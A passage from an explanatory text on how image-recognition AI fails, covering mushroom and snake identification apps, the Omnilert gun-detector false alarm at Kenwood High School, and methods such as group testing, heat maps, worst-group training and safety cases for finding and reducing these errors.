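| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
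| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The study is too imprecise to rank the apps. The confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's 49% accuracy runs from 0% to 100%. Accuracy also doesn't measure danger directly, because an app that confuses two poisonous species does no harm to someone who discards both.

Newer apps still misidentify mushrooms. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, describes a study in *npj Science of Food* that tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One mushroom was identified as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply for mushrooms that were young, partly hidden or already cleaned for cooking.

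Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* describes foragers who needed hospital treatment after eating mushrooms that AI tools had wrongly identified as edible. It gives no rate for such cases because nobody counts the meals made with mushrooms that apps have identified as edible. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, adds that a reassuring answer can delay treatment for poisoning. The review cites a warning from the French health agency ANSES against eating any mushroom identified only by an app.

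### Chatbots that warn the user

Unlike a classifier that only lists species, a multimodal model can add a warning to its answer. In September 2026 the software company Quesma tested nine multimodal models on photographs from FungiTastic, a collection of about 350,000 observations of 6,000 species with labels that experts checked (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2025).

The first test used 1,040 photographs of 55 mushroom species, edible and poisonous, and required each model to list five species names and nothing else. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 65% of its first guesses correct, compared with 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra was stronger at mathematics and puzzles, so general ability was a poor guide to knowledge of mushrooms.

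In the second test, Quesma showed the models 360 photographs of poisonous species and asked what the mushroom was, which produced 3,240 answers. Only one answer, from Gemini, named an edible species without any warning. It called a poisonous brown roll-rim a shiitake. The models were still often wrong about the species. All eight published answers to the roll-rim photograph named an edible species, but seven told the user not to eat it.

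The models also differed in when they asked for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside:

| Model | Asked when its guess was right | Asked when its guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 81% |

Astra is the safest of these for a careless user, because every wrong guess it made came with a request for more information. But its requests hardly help users tell right guesses from wrong ones, because they came with most right guesses too. Gemini's requests are more informative, but 19% of its wrong guesses came without one. Warnings are similarly limited if nearly every answer ends with "don't eat it". They prevent poisoning only when people obey them, and they don't help people tell a deadly mushroom from a safe one.

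### Snakes that an app calls harmless

Snake apps have been tested less, and the little evidence there is looks worse. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms*, a 2026 review of tools for preventing and treating snakebite, found 13 that claimed to identify snakes with AI, including one that advertised an accuracy of more than 100%.

The review's team tried a few of these apps on 24 photographs. One returned no result for any of them. Another, Snake ID, performed as follows:

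| Result | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Correct species | 2 |
| No snake detected | 5 |
| Wrong venomous species | 7 |
| Called non-venomous | 10 |

Two right answers in 24 is an accuracy of 8%. The ten photographs in the last row matter most, because someone who trusts the answer may handle the snake or delay going to hospital after a bite. Naming the wrong venomous species is less dangerous but can still mislead, because some antivenoms work only against particular species. A sample of 24 is small, but a reliable app could not plausibly score this low by chance.

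### One gun in ten million views

Foragers take photographs because they have found a mushroom, but a security camera films all day and almost never films a gun. Suppose a detector examines 10 million camera views, one of which shows a gun. It has a sensitivity of 99% and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless views, a specificity of 99.999%.

- True alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- False alarms: about 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100
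- Share of alarms that are real: 0.99 ÷ 100.99, or about 1%

So a detector that is right on 99.999% of views still raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would barely change that ratio. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to cut its false alarms a hundredfold, to one in 10 million views.

A large camera network reaches these numbers quickly. If 7,000 cameras each supply one view a second, the detector examines about 605 million views a day and raises about 6,000 false alarms, an average of one every 14 seconds. Consecutive views from one camera are nearly identical, so the false alarms would come in clusters, and software could merge many of them.

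Rarity also distorts a detector's confidence through the label shift described at the start. Suppose half of the training views contained guns. A confidence of 90% then means that such a view is nine times as likely to occur with a gun as with a harmless object. If only one view in 10 million contains a gun in use, the same evidence raises the probability of a gun to only about 9 in 10 million, but a detector that doesn't correct for this will still display 90%.

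A detector can still be useful. A missed gun can lead to deaths, so a 1% chance of a gun easily justifies asking a person to look at a picture for a few seconds. Sending armed officers to a false alarm is much more harmful than having someone check a picture unnecessarily. The expected-cost rule therefore supports having a person check first and sending police only if that check finds a gun.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

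In 2023, Baltimore County's school system in Maryland bought Gun Detect, software from the security company Omnilert that looks for objects resembling firearms. It connected the software to the cameras at all 165 of its schools. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's staff review the alerts that pass a threshold and forward some of them to school safety staff, who decide whether to involve the police.

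On 20 October 2025 the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. The school system published this timeline, which Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) included in a statement to staff and families:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
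| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police drew their guns and handcuffed Allen. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of its findings. The detector had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond his fingers near his hip, and not to the crisp packet alone. An Omnilert spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the packet.

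The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the image on her phone. The inspector general found that zooming in could hide the notice that staff had cancelled the alert. The principal said she saw the notice only after contacting the police.

The inspector general's figures are consistent with what one would expect when the object sought is rare. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures apply to the same period, then of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required a police call. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of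 them were errors by the software.

### What the students allege

Allen and three friends sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and school and police officials, according to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil rights group representing the students. No court has ruled on these claims:

- The software gave a probability of 90% that a gun was present.
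- Omnilert's reviewers failed to spot the mistake and forwarded the alert.
- More than ten minutes after the cancellation, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer without checking whether the alert was still active.
- Officers handcuffed and searched all four students.
- More than 99% of the system's alerts in the county were false positives.

The last claim goes beyond the inspector general's finding, which was about how many alerts needed police. Fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts needed a police call, so the first claim, if true, suggests that the detector was badly overconfident, unless scores that high were very unusual.

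The students want damages and a court order that stops the county from using such detectors until it has proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but maintained that the system had responded as designed. After the students sued, the company apologised for their fear and was reviewing the claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which relays other outlets' reports. The school system accepted the inspector general's recommendations and retrained its administrators.

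Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general found no evidence of it, noting that the software analyzes moving objects, not race or gender. This does not rule out bias, because a model can make more errors for one group without receiving race as an input, as the skin classifiers did. Comparing false alarms per hour of filming across groups would be a better test.

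### Missed weapons and the claims of vendors

A detector can also miss a real gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert's system. A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026. According to Matthews, the suit alleges that the system was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting began. It also alleges that Omnilert had not properly explained how camera position, lighting and distance limit what the system can detect. No court has decided these claims yet.

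Vendors rarely publish the two numbers a school needs, the sensitivity and the number of false alarms per day at the same setting. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Evolv, which makes walk-through weapon scanners. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers about how well its scanners detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The scanners use electromagnetic sensors instead of photographs, but they involve the same trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. In one of the FTC's examples, a student carried a seven-inch knife through a scanner and stabbed a classmate.

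Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims about its scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case had concerned its past marketing, not whether the scanners worked. The company kept other school customers. Parker and Pryce mention a $5.5 million deal with Baltimore City's schools in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*.

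### Tanks in the snow

Armed forces also search for rare objects, and an enemy may choose the conditions in which their recognition systems have to work. In February 2024 Bloomberg published accuracy figures for Maven, a US military system that picks out possible targets in images from drones and satellites. Analysts in the army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

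The figures are nearly three years old. Image encoders have improved a lot since then, so the figures describe the system of early 2024, not what armies use now. The size of the drop in accuracy in snow is still informative, and it is consistent with the civilian tests on changed images.

A commander needs to know how often a system mistakes other vehicles for tanks, as well as what share of the tanks it finds. Suppose a search area contains ten tanks and 990 other vehicles, and the system finds 60% of the tanks but mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for tanks. It reports six real tanks and about 20 false ones. If the other vehicles include buses and farm machinery, the false reports would do more harm than the missed tanks.

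### What human review can correct

A person who checks alerts can remove many false alarms. In the example with 10 million views, if a reviewer rejected 96% of false alarms and accepted 99% of real ones, about one in five of the alerts the reviewer forwards would show a gun, compared with one in 100 before review.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer does not tend to share the detector's mistakes. Their mistakes will often overlap, because an object that the software misclassifies as a gun may also look like one to a person viewing the same blurred frame. At Kenwood the first reviewers forwarded the alert and the second group cancelled it within two minutes, so another look at the same picture can help. Extra information would help more. Like the model, a mushroom expert who receives only the photograph cannot check the smell, the base of the stem or the colour of the spores.

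Staff review only the pictures that the software flags, so they cannot catch a gun that it misses. A lower threshold would flag more guns but also produce more false alarms. Reviewers who are tired or have rejected hundreds of alerts in a row may start to reject them by habit. Others trust the software over the evidence in front of them, as some mammogram readers did when the AI was wrong.

A correct review also has to reach everyone who might act on the alert. At Kenwood it did not, and a cancelled alert about a possible gun became a report of a person with a weapon. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that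 dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. These steps would make an armed response to a cancelled alert much less likely, though they would not change the detector's error rate.

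## Which methods find and reduce these errors?

Testing a classifier separately on each group of images exposes failures that its average accuracy hides. Retraining it on images where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer often removes much of the error. Both methods are harder to use when nobody knows which groups matter. Adjusting a finished model usually takes less computation than retraining it, but many adjustments help only with particular kinds of image. If a model keeps updating itself on unlabelled images, its accuracy can collapse.

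### Testing group by group

Testers can define groups by combining each category with a suspected shortcut. For example, tissue slides from two hospitals fall into four groups: tumour and healthy slides from each hospital. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) built a training set in which the hospital predicted the label for 98% of slides. A small ResNet trained on it was 99.0% accurate on validation slides with the same imbalance, but only 55.3% accurate on a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, and 9.2% accurate in the worst group.

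The 200 validation slides included only two from each small group. Measured accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is also a poor guide to whether a correction has worked.

When testers do not know which groups to check, a program can search for them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use labels, image metadata, or clusters of similar embeddings to look for what errors have in common. A person still has to work out what the images in each group share.

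A wide search also finds groups that score badly by chance. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on every kind of image and a program checks 100 groups of 20 images each. About four groups will score 75% or less by chance, so testers need new images of the same kind to confirm a finding.

### Heat maps and how to check them

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. One method of making these maps, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with a category's score and divides it among the numbers in the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score. If a score of 10 for "smiling" splits into 2 for the mouth, 7 for a watermark and 1 for everything else, the watermark contributed most. Delzer and Bender saw this kind of pattern after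 training a classifier on celebrity photographs in which smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark.

Some heat maps look convincing but reveal little about the model. One way to check is to replace the trained parameters with random numbers. The map should then change completely, because the network has lost everything it learned. Some methods fail this check, including guided backpropagation, whose maps still outline the object because they mostly trace edges.

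A second check is to hide the highlighted region and measure how much performance falls. When Achara and colleagues masked the regions that their maps linked to the real task, classification became substantially worse, so those regions mattered for classification. Masking also makes the image unusual, which may cause part of the drop.

Checking a few heat maps can miss a shortcut that appears in only some images, so a method called SpRAy sorts many maps into clusters. Delzer and Bender found that it worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was a watermark, only 20% of the images in one small group belonged there. On some tissue slides, SpRAy picked out a black bar instead of the difference in stain. Fully automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand, already knowing which shortcut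 they were looking for.

Achara and colleagues compare maps from three models: the one under test, one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, and one trained to predict the category from balanced data. They then group images by where the shortcut's influence appears. The groups had different error rates, and checking the riskiest groups first found a large share of the errors. This method also requires a shortcut to be suspected in advance, because someone has to label it before the second model can learn to predict it.

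### Features inside the model

Heat maps show where the evidence is but not what it is, which is a problem for a shortcut such as a red tint over the whole picture. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's activity into separate features. It learns to rebuild each embedding from a few items on a long list:

embedding ≈ constant + sum of (strength × direction) over the active features

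In *From What to How*, the audit that found over 220 failure cases in CLIP, the list had 30,000 features, with at most 64 active for any image. The audit had four steps:

1. For each ImageNet category, measure how much each feature normally adds to the score of that category's own pictures.
2. Find pictures of other things that CLIP confidently assigns to the category.
3. Flag features that contribute far more to these pictures than normal. A common threshold is three standard deviations above the average.
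4. Inspect the flagged features and pictures by hand.

There were four kinds of failure: ambiguous words such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text visible in the picture, and shortcuts. Most of the features were hard to interpret, although the strongest tended to be clearer. An audit like this can therefore miss failures that involve features nobody can interpret.

Once researchers have identified an unwanted feature, they can set its strength to zero while the model is in use. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* with the 495 features, out of 49,152, that responded to written words. On three sets of objects with misleading text attached, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points.

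The same approach did little to reduce errors caused by backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a test made by pasting birds onto images of land or water, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. It reached 36.6% when Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four percentage points. A background may be spread over many features that also carry useful information, which would make it harder to remove than text.

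### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so small groups hardly count. Suppose two groups each make up 49% of the images and have a loss of 0.1, and two others each make up 1% and have a loss of 2.0. The average is only 0.14. Worst-group training, often called Group DRO, uses a different objective:

minimise over the parameters: the largest average loss of any group

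A program gives each group of images a weight and raises that weight while the group's loss is high. This resembles adversarial training, but it searches over groups instead of changes to pixels.

Worst-group training can fail when a large network memorises the small groups. If a group has eight training images, the network can bring their loss close to zero and still fail on new images of the same kind. The method therefore needs strong weight decay or early stopping.

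Worst-group training also needs a list of the groups. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proved that any division into groups includes at least one group whose omission causes one of two problems. Either ordinary training would already have met the worst-group objective for the remaining groups, or that objective allows a solution that is worse than ordinary training for the omitted group. The proof does not show that such harm is common. On the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, training on groups defined partly by race but not by gender still raised accuracy in the worst combination of race and gender from 41.7% to 69.6%.

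### Retraining only the last layer

Terven and colleagues improved accuracy on rare categories by retraining only the scoring layer on balanced data. This step, called last-layer retraining, can also weaken a shortcut. For example, the encoder might detect both the bird and the water, while the scoring layer gives the water too much weight. If half the water birds in the balanced set stand on land, the water no longer helps identify them.

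The results suggest that balancing the data for the scoring layer helps only if the encoder is good enough, because the scoring layer cannot use features that the encoder never learned. Gourabathina and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0% with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues, who tested generative classifiers on tissue slides, tried it on Waterbirds with networks trained from scratch and got a worst-group accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training.

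### Adding images that break the shortcut

If developers know the shortcut, they can create training examples in which it no longer predicts the label. *From What to How* describes a melanoma classifier, built on a CLIP-style encoder, that was less likely to predict melanoma when an image had a red tint. Adding red to the test images cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The researchers then retrained the scoring layer on embeddings with random amounts of the "red" feature added. After retraining, the same tint lowered melanoma accuracy by about 5 points instead of 21.

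Counterfactual knowledge distillation looks for such examples automatically. An image generator changes each picture slightly until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher decides whether the true category has changed too. If the prediction went from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark became bolder, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling" and the method adds the edited picture to the training set.

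Delzer and Bender compared these methods on small, heavily biased datasets, most with only eight training images in each small group. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the groups. "Shortcut penalty" refers to RR-ClArC, which estimates the shortcut's direction in the embedding and penalises the network for responding to it.

| Task and shortcut | No correction | Last layer | Worst group | Shortcut penalty | Edited images |
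|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour, hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour, hospital linked to one category only | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Edited images gave the best result on six of the study's nine datasets but no improvement on one of the tumour sets. The comparison favours this method because its teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, gave it information that the other methods lacked. Bender also helped to develop the method.

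Last-layer retraining had little loss left to reduce, because its balanced images came from the original training set and the networks had already memorised nearly all of them. Retraining did much better on the follicles, where each group had 93 images. The middle three corrections also need group labels. When the labels came from SpRAy instead of the true records, the shortcut penalty's result on smiling faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0%.

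### Changing a pretrained model without losing its strengths

A pretrained encoder can recognise drawings, night scenes and odd angles, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of photographs can damage these abilities. The loss is measured only on the new photographs, so training can change parameters needed to recognise other kinds of images. A new, randomly initialised scoring layer makes this worse, because its large early errors also alter the encoder.

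Averaging the old and new parameters undoes part of the damage:

final parameter = (1 − α) × old value + α × new value

With α at 0.5, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. Averaging can work here because the new model started from the old one, so the two still process images in similar ways. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points would usually produce a network that performs poorly. A good α keeps most of the accuracy gained on the new task and restores some of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar images, but finding it requires test images of both kinds. Joseph and colleagues describe a method called PAINT that fine-tunes CLIP on pictures with misleading text and then mixes the new parameters with the original ones.

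Another option is to limit what adaptation can change. The method from Gourabathina and colleagues keeps the original model and adds a small correction to its scores. It gives more weight to images on which the model assigned a low probability to the correct label, then finds the few directions in which their embeddings vary most. It learns a correction along those directions only. For a ResNet-50 with two categories, the scoring layer has 4,096 weights, while a correction along ten directions has 20.

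Without any group labels, this restricted method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 90.1%, while a version that could change the whole scoring layer reached 82.0%. On CheXpert, the restricted method raised it from 41.7% to 75.3%, and the unrestricted version reached 56.4%. Simple last-layer retraining did about as well as the restricted method, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 75.8% on CheXpert, but the restricted method was clearly better at recognising blond hair, with 82.8% compared with 73.7%.

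The gain on CheXpert came with a drop in average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%. Mislabelled images are also a risk for this method, because they look like errors by the model and get extra weight.

### Models that adapt while in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the images it receives, without labels. A method called TPT does this for CLIP one image at a time:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it.
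2. Keep the copies that produce the most confident answers.
3. Adjust the numbers that represent the text prompt so that the averaged probabilities concentrate on fewer categories.
4. Classify the image, then reset the prompt.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares more than 20 such methods under the same conditions. The table shows average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet, on ten sets of specialised categories such as aircraft and flowers, and on images with artificial damage such as noise and blur.

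| Method | What it adapts | Altered ImageNet | Specialised | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPT | Text prompt | 59.9% | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| ZERO | Nothing, but copies of the image vote | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
| TPS | Embedding of each category name | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | Running estimate of category proportions | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | Scaling of features inside the encoder | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

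No method was best for all three kinds of image. Noise and blur change the typical size of the numbers inside the encoder, so rescaling those numbers helps most on noisy or blurred images. Accuracy on specialised categories improves more with information gathered over many images. Averages also hide some losses. For example, TPS raised accuracy on textures from 44.4% to 54.3% but lowered it on pet breeds from 88.2% to 80.7%. Two methods cut accuracy on damaged images to below 5%.

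Letting the changes accumulate is riskier. When the researchers stopped resetting TPT's prompt, accuracy was good for the first 500 images, fell below 10% within four blocks of 500, and ended near 3%. The method adjusts the prompt to make predictions more confident, whether or not they are correct, so an early mistake can make later mistakes more confident. A system that needs information from earlier images can store them separately without changing its parameters.

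Adaptation also takes time. TPT took 0.35 seconds per image, and a version that generates extra pictures took 21 seconds, or nearly 44 hours for all of ImageNet-A.

### Classifiers that explain the whole image

The generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tried on tissue slides are a larger departure from ordinary training. They estimate how probable the whole image is for each category, then choose the category with the highest value of:

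probability of the image given the category × how common the category is

Besides their gain on tissue slides, these models did better in the worst group on three other image tests:

| Test | Ordinary | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Satellite images from later years | 27.5% | 35.8% |

All of these models were trained from scratch. The ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, so pretraining plus a correction that takes little compute may be the better choice where a suitable encoder exists. Generative classifiers can also be less accurate than ordinary ones. When Li and colleagues made the real feature vary more within each category in simulations, the ordinary classifier became the more accurate of the two on both familiar and shifted data.

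Training took about three days on one graphics card. Using the model is a bigger problem because it predicts the noise in each image 100 times per category. This takes 200 runs of the network for two categories and would take 100,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Dropping unlikely categories early reduces the number of runs, but Li and colleagues still call the computation needed to classify images "impractically high".

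### Monitoring after release

Conditions change after release, so developers need to keep checking the model. A drift alarm compares recent images with images from the time of release, using their embeddings, the model's confidence, how often it abstains or how often it gives each answer. Suppose a mushroom app initially labelled 10% of photographs "death cap". In a week with 1,000 photographs, random variation would usually keep that share between about 8% and 12%, so a rise to 14% would be worth investigating. A new phone camera might have changed the pictures, or people might simply be photographing more death caps because it is autumn.

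A drop in average confidence can warn that a classifier has become less accurate. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* reports a correlation of 0.92 between the average confidence and the accuracy of a batch of images, where 1 would be perfect. But confidence falls much less than accuracy on sharp photographs of unfamiliar subtypes, so the absence of a large drop does not prove that the model is working.

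Experts can measure accuracy directly by labelling a random sample of photographs from the field. If they label 400 and the classifier is right on 90%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. But if one photograph in 1,000 shows a death cap, a sample this size will probably contain none. Reviewers can also check photographs to which the model gives a noticeable probability of "death cap", but they will still miss death caps that the model confidently labels as something else. Some correct labels arrive late, as they did for the missed cancers in the Swedish mammography trial.

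Retraining on new images can fix these errors and create others. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 saved images and the new one on 920. The new model may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40. If those 40 are images of vipers that it now labels harmless, the update has made the app more dangerous while raising its accuracy. Adding a category can have a similar effect, because the model may mistake existing species for a new one that looks like them.

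Developers can catch many such losses by comparing the two models image by image, with separate results for dangerous categories and for every serious failure found so far. They can also run the new model alongside the old one for a while without acting on its answers, and keep the old version ready in case they need to go back. They have to keep monitoring after the switch because an apparent fix may not last, as Waymo found with closed motorway lanes.

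## What evidence would justify relying on such a model?

A test score can justify relying on a recognition model when failures are frequent enough to count, or when they do little harm. For rare and serious failures, no practical test is large enough. Developers then need a broader argument that covers the conditions of use, the rest of the system and what happens when the model makes a mistake. Rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices increasingly call for such an argument, but as of late 2026 some of them are still drafts and others do not apply yet.

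### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of images. The chance that it gets n independent images right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a perfect run less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 50,000 correct answers out of 50,000, the upper limit on the failure rate is 6 in 100,000. At a rate just under that limit, a camera system that checks ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would still make about two errors an hour.

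*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to support three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
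| The cars' rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars' rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

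Fleets are larger now. At the same pace, the 1,212 cars in Waymo's 2025 recall would drive 161 million miles in about seven months, but 11 billion miles would still take them more than 40 years. A big improvement is much easier to show than a small one. Cars ten times safer than people would have a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with 9% for cars that are 20% safer.

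Safety engineers discussed the report on a mailing list when it came out. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. About a million miles might then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that this works only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers in the comparison, and meet them equally often.

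A test's error estimate applies in use only if the test pictures represent the pictures the classifier will be given. Suppose a classifier never fails in daylight but fails on 1% of night pictures. A perfect score on 50,000 daylight pictures would support an error rate below 6 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. If a tenth of the pictures in use are taken at night, the true rate is 100 in 100,000.

The images must also be independent. If the 50,000 pictures are frames from 50 videos, they may provide little more evidence than 50 trials, which would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. Updating the model weakens the evidence further, because the earlier results came from a different version.

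### Equal scores, different models

Even a well-designed test can fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. If cows always stand on grass in the training and test pictures and no other animal does, a model that detects only grass can score as well as one that recognises cows. The random numbers used at the start of training may determine which of the two models a developer gets.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test images but behave differently elsewhere. Shortcuts are a different problem, because two models trained in the same way should both learn a shortcut that helps on the training data.

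Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with only the random starting point changed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst copies were probably around ten points apart. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones.

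Pretraining on more data did not remove the variation between copies. The team also pretrained a larger model on 300 million images and fine-tuned it 30 times. Its copies varied less than the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They varied more on low-contrast pictures, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the ResNet-50 copies.

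D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical classifier. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more in performance on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the variation.

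Evidence about an earlier copy of a model may not carry over to a retrained one, even if the data, the design and the headline score are the same. Developers therefore need to test the exact copy they will release, under the conditions that matter, and repeat those tests after retraining.

### From a test score to a safety case

A safety case puts test results into a wider argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition: a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Their method, developed at the University of York, has six stages:

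1. **Scope.** Work out how the model could contribute to an accident, given the rest of the system and where it will operate.
2. **Requirements.** Turn that into something measurable.
3. **Data.** Specify, collect and check the images for training and testing.
4. **Learning.** Train the model and test it during development.
5. **Verification.** Test it on images that had no influence on training.
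6. **Deployment.** Put the model into the full system and test the whole.

Each stage ends with a written argument that includes its assumptions, and a bad result can send the team back to an earlier stage.

The second stage is harder than it sounds. A car's designers may want it to identify pedestrians at a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. One resulting requirement for the model might be that each box it draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

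Fallbacks affect how much evidence is needed to justify relying on the model. If a conventional sensor can catch some of the model's misses, the team can set a less demanding requirement for the model. A person can also be the fallback, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that the safety case must account for people's tendency to trust machines too much. In cancer screening, for example, the requirement depends on how closely an independent clinician checks the output.

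### Pedestrian braking, step by step

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages to an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. They restricted it to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The system first uses radar to detect an object that the car will hit within four seconds. A camera model then classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the model classifies the object as a pedestrian and the result passes both checks.

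The team identified two dangers. The system could miss a pedestrian, but the driver could then still brake. It could also brake for something harmless, which the driver cannot prevent. The table gives three of the targets and the results on the final test images, with and without the check for unfamiliar pictures.

| Measure | Target | Camera model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
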